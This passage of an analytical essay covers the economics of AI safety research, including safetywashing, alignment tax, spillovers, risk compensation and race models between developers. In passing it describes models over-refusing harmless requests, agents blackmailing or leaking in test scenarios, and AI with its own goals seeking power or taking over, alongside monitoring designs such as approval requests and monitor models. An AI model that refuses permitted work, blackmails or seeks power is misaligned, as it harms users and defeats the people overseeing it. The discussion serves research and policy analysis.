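| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they studied tracked capability closely. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing.

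The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also improves when the model is right more often. A measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

These figures show that more capable models do better on certain safety tests, which could be true even if safety research had no spillovers. They therefore don't show that safety research makes models more capable. A property that correlates highly with capabilities can still matter for safety. For example, a chatbot that gives less false medical advice is safer, even if every better model improves in the same way. But a high correlation suggests that developers will improve the property anyway, so public money would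 probably add more elsewhere. The models are also old, with Llama 3 and Mixtral among the most capable.

Newer studies support part of the result. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests. Model rankings on some kinds of safety test, including ethics and bias, correlated more with capability than with one another. In one question from a popular bias test, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues also found that results on tests scored by an AI judge tended to correlate with one another whatever the tests were meant to measure, so some correlations between tests reflect their format.

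Tests of how AI agents behave show a weaker link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to act dangerously, found a correlation of about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models but also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly capable and much safer.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 2024 and 2025, using GPQA, the former supervision test, as part of its measure of capability. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (correlation −0.44). Adding 19 more models weakened the negative correlation to −0.16, though that change could be due to chance.

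The same study shows how easily a small sample can mislead. A correlation of −0.64 across seven models suggested a tradeoff between recognising harmless behaviour and avoiding harmful tasks, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used a better sample of 26 models, but their moderate correlations should still be treated with caution.

### When safety costs performance

Safety work can also make a model worse at other things. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the cost, known as the alignment tax, as

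alignment tax = general test score before safety training − score after it

If safety training lowers a model's score from 80% to 77%, the tax is 3 percentage points. If the score rises, the tax is negative and the training has produced a spillover. In the four-developer example, a tax that cost each developer 2 for every unit of safety would cut the supply of safety from 5 units to 3.

Much recent work concerns reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research showing that safety training can disturb a model's reasoning and that training a model to reason can badly damage its safety. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) likewise found that two models with strong reasoning scores, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, did much worse on safety tasks than models trained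 with its method to reason specifically about safety.

How much safety training reduces a model's capabilities depends on how developers do it. Some researchers freeze the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning, while others use shorter examples or rewrite them to resemble the model's own output. *SAVeR²* (2026) selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that meet several checkable standards. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

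A method can also burden a company because it is hard to add to the existing process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts this difficulty as part of the tax. The paper's method adds artificial text to the data used in the first stage of training. This requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

General test scores don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model can keep its scores while becoming less useful to, for example, a biologist whose harmless questions it refuses. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Better engineering can reduce this problem, as Anthropic's retrained biology filter did.

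Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's view of these tradeoffs. They discuss several design choices that could make advanced AI safer, most of them at some cost:

| Design choice | How it helps safety | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before important actions | The user can stop a mistake | Time and attention |
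| Pick at random from the best few actions | The AI is less likely to exploit a flaw in its goal | Much weaker planning |
| Remove predictions of AI misbehaviour from training data | The AI is less likely to act them out | Some general ability, including for safety research |
| Have another AI monitor the first | It can catch dangerous actions | Computing power, delay and privacy |
| Have the AI write out its reasoning | People can check it | Sometimes nothing, because it can improve the answers |

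They doubt that the second choice's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. For the others, they recommend measuring both the safety gain and the performance loss in conditions close to real use, then working to make the safe designs perform better. If a safe design scores 80 on performance and a riskier one scores 90, raising the safe design's score to 88 removes most of the reason to choose the riskier one.

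Shah and colleagues give written reasoning as an example of a choice that can improve both safety and capabilities. Working through a problem in steps helps a model solve it and lets people inspect its reasoning, at least when the steps reflect how the model really reached its answer. But they warn that explaining everything in a form people can read might slow down future agents, which would give developers a reason to drop it. Developers might also drop requests for approval. Users tolerate these requests now partly because agents make so many mistakes, and as agents become more reliable, customers may pay for the ones that ask less.

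## When capability spillovers cancel the safety gain

A capability spillover makes safety work more profitable, so developers do more of it. But more capable AI can also be more dangerous, and most of that danger falls on people other than the developers. A spillover can therefore increase safety work while making that work less valuable to society.

In the four-developer example, each unit of safety brings its maker a private return of 4 and is worth 1 to each developer and 20 to outsiders. Suppose each unit also makes the developer's models more capable, which earns it a further s = 2. The added capability raises the risk of a catastrophe, at an expected cost of h to each developer and H to outsiders. A developer acting alone now supplies

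a + s + g − h

and the best amount for everyone is

a + s + 4(g − h) + G − H

or zero if that sum is negative.

| | h | H | Each supplies alone | Best for everyone | Net benefit to everyone, per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 0 | 0 | 5 | 28 | 127.5 |
| Spillover, small hazard | 0.25 | 5 | 6.75 | 24 | 139.2 |
| Spillover, large hazard | 1.5 | 26 | 5.5 | 0 | −26.1 |

With the small hazard, each unit causes 6 of harm in total for a capability gain of 2, so the best amount falls. People are still better off than they would be without the spillover, because developers were supplying far too little safety and the extra profit leads them to supply more. If the harm to outsiders rose above about 6.7, the spillover would leave people worse off.

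With the large hazard, each unit produces 30 of benefit and 32 of harm, so the best amount is zero. But a developer receives 7 of the benefit and bears only 1.5 of the harm, so it supplies 5.5 units, more than it would if the spillover didn't exist.

In general, a spillover increases supply if s is larger than h. Developers supply too much if a unit of safety work does more harm than good to everyone except its maker, which happens when H + 3h is larger than G + 3g. In the example, the good is 23, and the harm is 5.75 with the small hazard and 30.5 with the large one. A subsidy for safety work would therefore help if the hazard is small but do damage if it is large.

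These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured h or H, and the harm may not be proportional to the amount of work. More capable AI also helps outsiders, for example by finding new medicines, so H is the harm left after subtracting such benefits.

### Safer technology, riskier use

Safety research can also fail to reduce danger even if it doesn't make AI more capable. People often take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which economists call risk compensation. For example, a driver wearing a seat belt may drive a little faster.

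Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* applies the idea to AI, using the safety-performance tradeoff (SPT) model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. It describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A few years later, the systems on sale are as risky as before, because the companies have used the discovery to build more powerful ones.

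Suppose a developer decides how many hours its AI agent may work without a person checking on it. Longer hours win customers, and each doubling is worth about $14 million a year. Each hour also adds r to the yearly chance of a serious accident, which would cost the developer L. Its profit in millions of dollars is

20·ln(t) − L·r·t

where t is the number of hours. Profit is highest when t = 20/(L·r), so the total risk, r·t, is 20/L. That total doesn't depend on r. If research halves the risk per hour, the developer doubles the hours and the chance of an accident stays the same.

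But there may be a limit to how far the developer can go. Suppose agents lose track of their work after eight hours, so running them longer is worth nothing. Suppose also that a careful developer would lose $500 million in an accident, and a careless one thinks it would lose only $200 million.

| Risk per hour | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 hours, 4% risk | 8 hours, 8% risk |
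| 0.5% | 8 hours, 4% risk | 8 hours, 4% risk |
| 0.25% | 8 hours, 2% risk | 8 hours, 2% risk |

The first improvement halves the careless developer's risk and leaves the careful developer's risk unchanged. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same odd conclusion that small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already pushing performance to its limit. Among more careful companies, only a large improvement is sure to reduce risk.

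A capability spillover weakens even that reassurance. If the research that halved the risk per hour also let agents keep track of their work for 12 hours, the careless developer would move to 12 hours, and its risk would fall only from 8% to 6%.

The research still benefits the careful developer and its customers, who get an agent that works alone for longer. But risk compensation leaves outsiders facing the same danger as before, so the benefit is private.

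Seat belts and bicycle helmets still save lives because people offset only part of the added safety by taking more risks. Competition can lead AI companies to offset all of a safety gain, since a developer that stays at four hours may lose customers to one that moves to eight. In the model, a safety improvement can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

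Anthropic's biology filter allowed it to release Fable 5 earlier, so the company took some of the safeguard's value as performance. This doesn't show that total risk rose. If the number of serious accidents held steady while the accident rate per task fell, that would be better evidence of full risk compensation.

Some developers might become more careful as they become more capable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that takes the risks seriously but has to hurry because a dangerous competitor is a year behind. If each gain in speed is worth less to the developer than the last, becoming more capable leads it to spend more on safety. The effect is weaker in practice, because advances reach competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

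Redwood Research also points out that such models assume developers choose the precautions that reduce risk most cheaply. A company under pressure from regulators or its own staff may instead choose whatever satisfies them. A cheaper safety method might then change nothing, because neither group was demanding it.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

A safety method that also makes training more efficient works much like a fall in the price of computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what such a fall does to safety. In their model, developers compete for a prize, and each splits its compute between performance and safety:

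performance: p = B·X_p^β

safety: s = A·X_s^α / p^θ

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with more of it. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the prize, but a disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer. The variable s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 10% chance of one.

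If the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely when θ is below α/β and more likely when it is above, because multiplying all the compute by c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ). Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples the compute it uses for both safety and performance. Its performance doubles, while its risk falls if θ is below 1 and rises if θ is above 1.

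| θ | Safety multiplied by | Chance of causing a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | 13.6% |

The same equations give a test for spillovers. A discovery that improves safety and performance raises both A and B. If spending doesn't change, safety improves only if A grows by a larger factor than B^θ does. For example, a method that raises A by 20% and B by 15% improves safety by about 4% if θ is 1, but reduces it by about 9% if θ is 2. Developers would then adjust their spending, so this is only a first approximation.

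Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues suggest it could be low, or even negative, where customers buy only products that are both safe and capable, as with self-driving cars. It is probably higher when performance means letting the same system do more, such as driving on city streets as well as motorways. They also cite a 2022 finding that models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger, but those models were far weaker than today's.

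A government could instead give cheap compute to one developer. With a large enough subsidy, the chance of a disaster falls towards zero, because competitors can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values performance for its own sake, it may spend the subsidy on performance rather than safety.

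Smaller subsidies can backfire, even when they go to a safety-conscious developer, because its competitor may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidising the less fearful one is often better. That developer can then relax a little, and its competitor won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Subsidising a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve works more reliably if its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

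These results are less certain than the formulas make them look. Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve the full model algebraically, so they checked each claim by computer for many combinations of values. The model also leaves out companies that enter or quit the market and treats compute as the only input.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that, with few companies, extra resources may give each of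 them room to invest in safety as well as capability. Limiting access to chips could therefore make an industry with few companies less safe. The model can't be used to determine how cheaper compute affects today's industry without better estimates of its main quantities.

### Aligned with whom?

Better alignment can create a hazard even if it adds nothing to a model's knowledge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an AI system that does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things.

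The argument concerns future AI that is better than people at practically every intellectual task. If such a system has goals of its own, it may seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Alignment reduces that danger by making the system pursue its designers' or users' goals. But alignment also makes the system more useful to someone who wants to seize power or build a biological weapon, because they need a system that reliably carries out long plans on their behalf, and a misaligned one would do this poorly.

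Suppose alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 1% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 4%. The combined risk falls only from about 6% to about 5%. If safeguards could keep the misuse risk at 1%, the combined risk would fall to about 2%.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reject the view that alignment must increase misuse by definition. How far it does depends on several conditions:

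- **Whose goals the AI serves.** An AI aligned with one company or government may ignore everyone else. One that gives weight to everybody's interests would have a reason to refuse a would-be dictator.
- **How complete the alignment is.** Partial alignment might prevent a takeover without making the AI a dependable weapon. It might also do the reverse, if a single harmful act is enough for a catastrophe.
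- **Whether the AI's goals follow its users' goals.** An AI that keeps adopting whatever its users currently want is easier to misuse than one whose goals stay fixed, but fixed goals can drift out of line with what people want.
- **Who has access.** A person chatting with a model can only try to trick it. Someone who can train it further may be able to remove its safeguards, and someone with the weights can also alter its internal workings directly.

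Current methods train models to be helpful and honest, which makes any dangerous instructions they give more useful. The methods also train models to be harmless, which is meant to stop them from giving such instructions, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles would also make it easier to train harmful systems.

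This is a good reason to worry about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, but a weaker reason to stop alignment research. Customers pay for models that follow instructions, so developers will make them controllable anyway. The case for stopping depends on how much further research adds to that control and how much it adds to the safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung acknowledge that companies gain by aligning AI with paying users even if that weakens protection against misuse. They examined only a few techniques, so their conclusion doesn't cover all alignment work.

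They are more optimistic about robustness research, which makes a model's behaviour harder to change with unusual or hostile inputs. This research has no obvious direct route to misuse, although it could make bad goals harder to correct. Independent risk assessments, clearer liability and checks on customers' identities could reduce both misuse and takeover. Releasing a model's weights is harder to judge. It helps independent safety researchers and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands, but it also lets more people misuse the model.

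### Which research to pursue

One response is to avoid safety work with large capability spillovers. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of anomaly detection, or recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. More accurate image-recognition models are usually better at detecting anomalies, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. They also prefer teaching models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, to training them on which answers users like, because users like smarter models. They reject the idea that a well-meaning team should race to build powerful AI first, because they doubt it could keep a large lead and think the money might do more good in safety research.

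*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argues that anyone who sees more than a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe should require far stronger evidence before speeding up public progress. It considers two defences familiar from the RLHF debate inadequate. One is that somebody else would soon do the same work, and the other is that delaying progress only makes it more abrupt later.

The case for avoiding work on a safety method would be strongest if the method greatly improved capabilities, nobody else was close to finding it, and developers responded to safer systems by taking more risks. A single paper by outside researchers probably matters less now that developers' own models do a growing share of their research, but those models may also put a published idea to use sooner.

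Others would accept some spillovers, because a system that is both safe and useful can take customers from a dangerous one. Suppose 10 million people use a model that causes four serious accidents a year per million users, or 40 in all. A new model causes only one per million and takes 60% of the market because it performs better. If the number of users stays the same, accidents fall to 22. But if better AI doubles the number of users and the market shares stay the same, accidents rise to 44. The argument therefore needs evidence that people are leaving less safe models, and that total use isn't growing fast enough to cancel the benefit.

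*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* proposes deliberately speeding up the AI abilities that help safety research most. Its main example is conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions that have no answer key, such as those in philosophy. A fair test would give the improved model to safety researchers and capabilities researchers and compare how much faster each group works. If both gain equally, the project has sped up AI in general.

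Slowing capabilities is also compatible with continuing safety research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports considerable effort to slow capabilities, but disagrees with campaigners who would almost entirely abandon technical safety work. In its view, that work is well worth doing even if alignment proves difficult, especially work on building AI systems that can safely do alignment research.

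### What to share with rivals

Sharing a safety method widely protects more people but also spreads any capability that comes with it, so Blomquist and colleagues warn that states may keep some methods to themselves. A compromise is to share only work that gives competitors little advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but work together on aviation safety information and standards.

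*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines what research could be shared between countries such as the United States and China. It considers whether cooperation would advance AI generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage. It judges that agreed safety procedures and methods for verifying claims are easier to share than computing infrastructure and evaluations.

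A method for proving how much compute a company used in training, for example, probably doesn't make its models more capable. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security, and a rival that helped design the method could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. Developing the method in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would reduce that risk. Agreed procedures mostly contain what everyone already knows, so they reveal little, but countries may try to shape them to favour their own companies.

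Sharing can also be part of a bargain. Jensen and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and Trager in which the leader in a technology race gives a competitor some of its technology, and the competitor drops out in return. The leader has a reason to offer this deal only if the two rivals aren't too close in capability.

To share selectively, researchers need to know how much a method improves capabilities, which they could measure by first trying it with a few developers. If the gain was small, they could publish the method. If it was large, restricting access would make sense only if those developers could keep the method secret.

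## Why racing harms everyone and pays each racer

Developers turn safety gains into extra speed because getting ahead of competitors benefits them. Racing means pushing to reach a more capable system first while giving up some safety. Like a round of testing, it yields a private and a public product jointly, but the public one is harmful. The racer gets a better chance at a private prize, such as customers or investment, but also creates a risk of a catastrophe that would hit all developers and the public, whoever caused it. This risk is a public bad because nobody can escape it by declining to race.

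Developers race too much because most of the harm falls on others, just as they supply too little safety because others get most of the benefit. Suppose each unit of racing earns one of the four developers 10 but undoes a unit of safety, a loss of 1 for each developer and 20 for outsiders. The cost of effort rises at the same rate as before. A developer acting alone subtracts only its own loss of 1 from the 10 and races up to 9 units. If it also counted the harm to the other three, it would stop at 6. Each developer therefore races 3 units more than is best for the four, the same amount by which it undersupplied safety when it ignored the benefit to the other three.

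Part of the prize is also business taken from competitors. If that part is 4 of the 10, the four developers together gain only 6 from each unit, and the best amount for them as a group falls to 2 units each. If outsiders are counted as well, the best amount is zero.

| | Payoff to each developer |
|---|---|
| All four race at 9 units | −22.5 |
| All four race at 2 units | 2 |
| Nobody races | 0 |
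| One stops while three race at 9 units | −63 for the one that stops, −1.5 for the others |

All four racers lose by racing, but any one of them would lose far more by stopping alone. It would give up its prize and some of its customers, and still face the risk the other three create. Most of the benefit of its stopping would go to outsiders, and much of the rest to its competitors.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped create the model, explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI leaders keep building while warning of disaster and asking for rules that bind everyone.

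### Skimping on safety to finish first

The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

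Each team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill matters relative to skimping on safety in deciding who wins the race.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, that *e* is 1, and that the best team leads the second by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without being overtaken. At 0.3, the second team could tie only by dropping all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster, so it doesn't try. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could lower its own safety level to just under 0.2 and win. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

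Knowing less makes the race safer. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, the model gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If a team that knows nothing about capabilities skimps on safety, it risks ruining a race it might have won anyway. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, and a leader that knows a rival is close skimps to stay ahead. The order of the last two rows can change. For example, when *e* is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk with two teams is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities.

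Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

The model assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point this out and suggest that the assumption might hold if a disaster led to a complete ban on the technology. Under this assumption, a team has no special reason to avoid being the one at fault. Suppose instead that a winner who caused a disaster lost an extra amount equal to the prize, perhaps through liability. A leader with a lead of 0.3 could then choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win, because the second team would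 have more to lose by undercutting it.

Sharing the prize also makes the race safer. Bova and his co-authors study a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives half to causes that all the teams value as much as their own profits, enmity effectively halves, and the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6. Companies often gain by joining the pledge, especially when the race is dangerous, but they have to trust the winner to pay.

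### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down

It seems natural that a large enough danger would make developers hold back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it need not, if all of them would suffer equally. Suppose the first to deploy AGI takes the whole prize V. Deployment costs I, and it is safe with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each side D. The payoffs are

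first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Going first is better for the developer whenever πV is larger than I, however large D is.

With I at 10, π at 50% and D at 100, a developer deploys for any prize above 20 but expects a profit only above 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the developer still deploys above 20, but the break-even prize rises to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers race at an expected loss.

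The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that somebody is certain to deploy and that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever does. If a developer can make a catastrophe even slightly less likely by delaying, it has some reason to wait, and that reason gets stronger as D increases.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which a developer's own speed does affect the danger, and quantifies the effect. Three developers race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for research that makes its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers.

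Compute doubles every six months, so a slower developer reaches each stage with more chips. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% moves the end of the period only from month 18 to about month 22.

Danger comes both from using a capable model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both dangers. Going slower gives that knowledge more time to accumulate before each stage, but it also lengthens exposure to the danger at each stage. In Gan's main scenario, the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the harm of longer exposure.

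A developer maximises

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, where H is the total hazard from all three developers. The second discounts a payoff that arrives after T months, at a rate r of 0.25% a month. In the third, B is the value of the developer's business, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning that prize. When the three developers are level, each has a one-third chance, and a year's head start over the other two raises a developer's chance to 55%.

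Delaying by a month lowers a developer's expected payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because its odds of winning get worse. The developer creates only a third of the hazard, so waiting alone gives it only a third of the safety that the industry would gain if all three developers waited. It therefore accepts another month only if a month's delay by everyone would cut H by at least about 0.083, enough to raise a 50% chance of survival to about 54%. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, waiting doesn't worsen any developer's odds of winning, and the developers take the whole hazard into account. Another month is then worthwhile if it cuts H by at least 0.0025.

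The prize and the uncounted hazard are separate reasons to hurry, and Gan removes them one at a time:

| Does speed help win the prize? | How much of its own hazard each developer counts | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (racing) | A third | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Yes | All | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No | A third | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
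| No (common rule) | All | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

A common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 5.8%, or by 69 percentage points, by removing the contest for the prize and making developers count all of their own hazard. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing it second, when developers already count all of their own hazard, lowers the risk from 33% to 5.8%, which is 39% of the total. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

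The order matters so much because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning, three times as much weight relative to that hazard.

Requiring more safety research reduces risk less if capability research isn't also limited. If each developer had to use 25% of its compute for safety, racers would raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. With a common rule on capability research as well, the risk would fall to 4.1%. With only the safety requirement, racers leave no compute for customers, which they can do only because Gan's payoffs omit the revenue from serving them.

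A rule that cut capability research to 0.06% of compute would almost halt it. Gan also considers common rules that delay the end of the period by at most a year. The best of these sets capability research at 7.7% of compute and lowers the risk to 47%.

### How far to trust these numbers

Gan's figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that competition for the prize is the main cause of racing in the real industry. It does show that impatience and uncounted hazard alone can't explain such a fast race if delay reduces risk by the equivalent of this many lives.

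The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the reduction if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. If the chance at full speed is below about 12%, the contest isn't needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and uncounted hazard would already push developers past it.

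The scenario also no longer holds if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, because the danger is then concentrated in so little time that moving through it faster considerably reduces exposure. Developers in the model can't adjust their research share based on who is ahead. The common rule maximises the developers' combined payoff, which excludes everyone else who would suffer in a catastrophe or benefit from better AI.

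### More developers, open research and a lone holdout

Gan finds that companies race harder when there are more of them, and so do Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, though they add companies in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more companies, and each company puts a larger share of its portion into speed. This raises both total speed and the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Mergers can therefore make the race safer in some circumstances. So can a cautious public project, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

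In Gan's model, each new developer brings its own compute. With two developers, each uses 11% of its compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, the share is 50% and the chance is 75%. With four, the share reaches 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. These figures assume that adding a developer doesn't increase the risk if the research share stays the same. If each developer adds its own hazard, developers may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, with up to five developers.

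The real market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. For language models, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. According to these models of racing, that is a bad sign only if the new competitors are close enough to the frontier to make the leaders hurry. A company that wins customers with cheap, older technology may not be close enough to do that.

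In Gan's model, publishing every discovery immediately would end the race because no developer could get ahead. Each developer's research would also speed up everyone equally, leaving it no private gain to offset the shared hazard, so all three developers would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign competitors can read it too.

This result also assumes that openness doesn't make research more productive. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) uses evidence from programming competitions to argue that disclosure can speed up progress because people build on one another's solutions. If so, open research would weaken the motive to race but get more progress out of each unit of compute. Armstrong and his co-authors' warning about information covers a different case, in which teams learn how strong their competitors are but can't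 use the competitors' discoveries.

One developer's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If one of Gan's three developers cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. The two slow down partly because the prize is large compared with the rest of their business. With a smaller prize, they might respond to a modest cut by speeding up. In other models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals choose to pause under some conditions.

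### Does the winner keep the prize?

A race makes less sense if the leader soon loses its lead, and the market for language models gives some reason to expect that. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where apps can buy access to many models, and found that new models gained most of their users within weeks and that apps commonly used several models at once. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% over the three years it covers. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), rapid efficiency gains also let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

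There are also reasons a lead might last. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, and businesses find it expensive to replace AI they have built into their software. Fradkin concludes that models differ enough for their providers to keep some power over prices. Today's chatbot market is also a poor guide to a market in which AI does most AI research, because a small lead could then grow by itself.

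*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), simulates that possibility for two competing economies. A leader can pull away because better AI helps build better AI, because the leader learns from wider use how to improve, or because higher income pays for more hardware. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the follower caught up or was catching up in 20% to 24% of the simulations. In 39% to 62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years.

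These percentages are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the model's inputs at random from deliberately wide ranges, several of which were not based on data. Sytsma also assumed that AGI would work reliably and could replace any human worker. The more useful finding is that a lead can become permanent without an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Developers may race because they expect the winner's lead to last, even if it would not. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race between states to the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Good evidence that leads fade could therefore make AI safer. In Gan's scenario, halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning cuts the risk from 75% to 49%. If a head start had no effect, the risk would be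 12%, which is still twice the risk under a common rule, because each developer would still ignore most of the hazard it creates.

### What delay would cost

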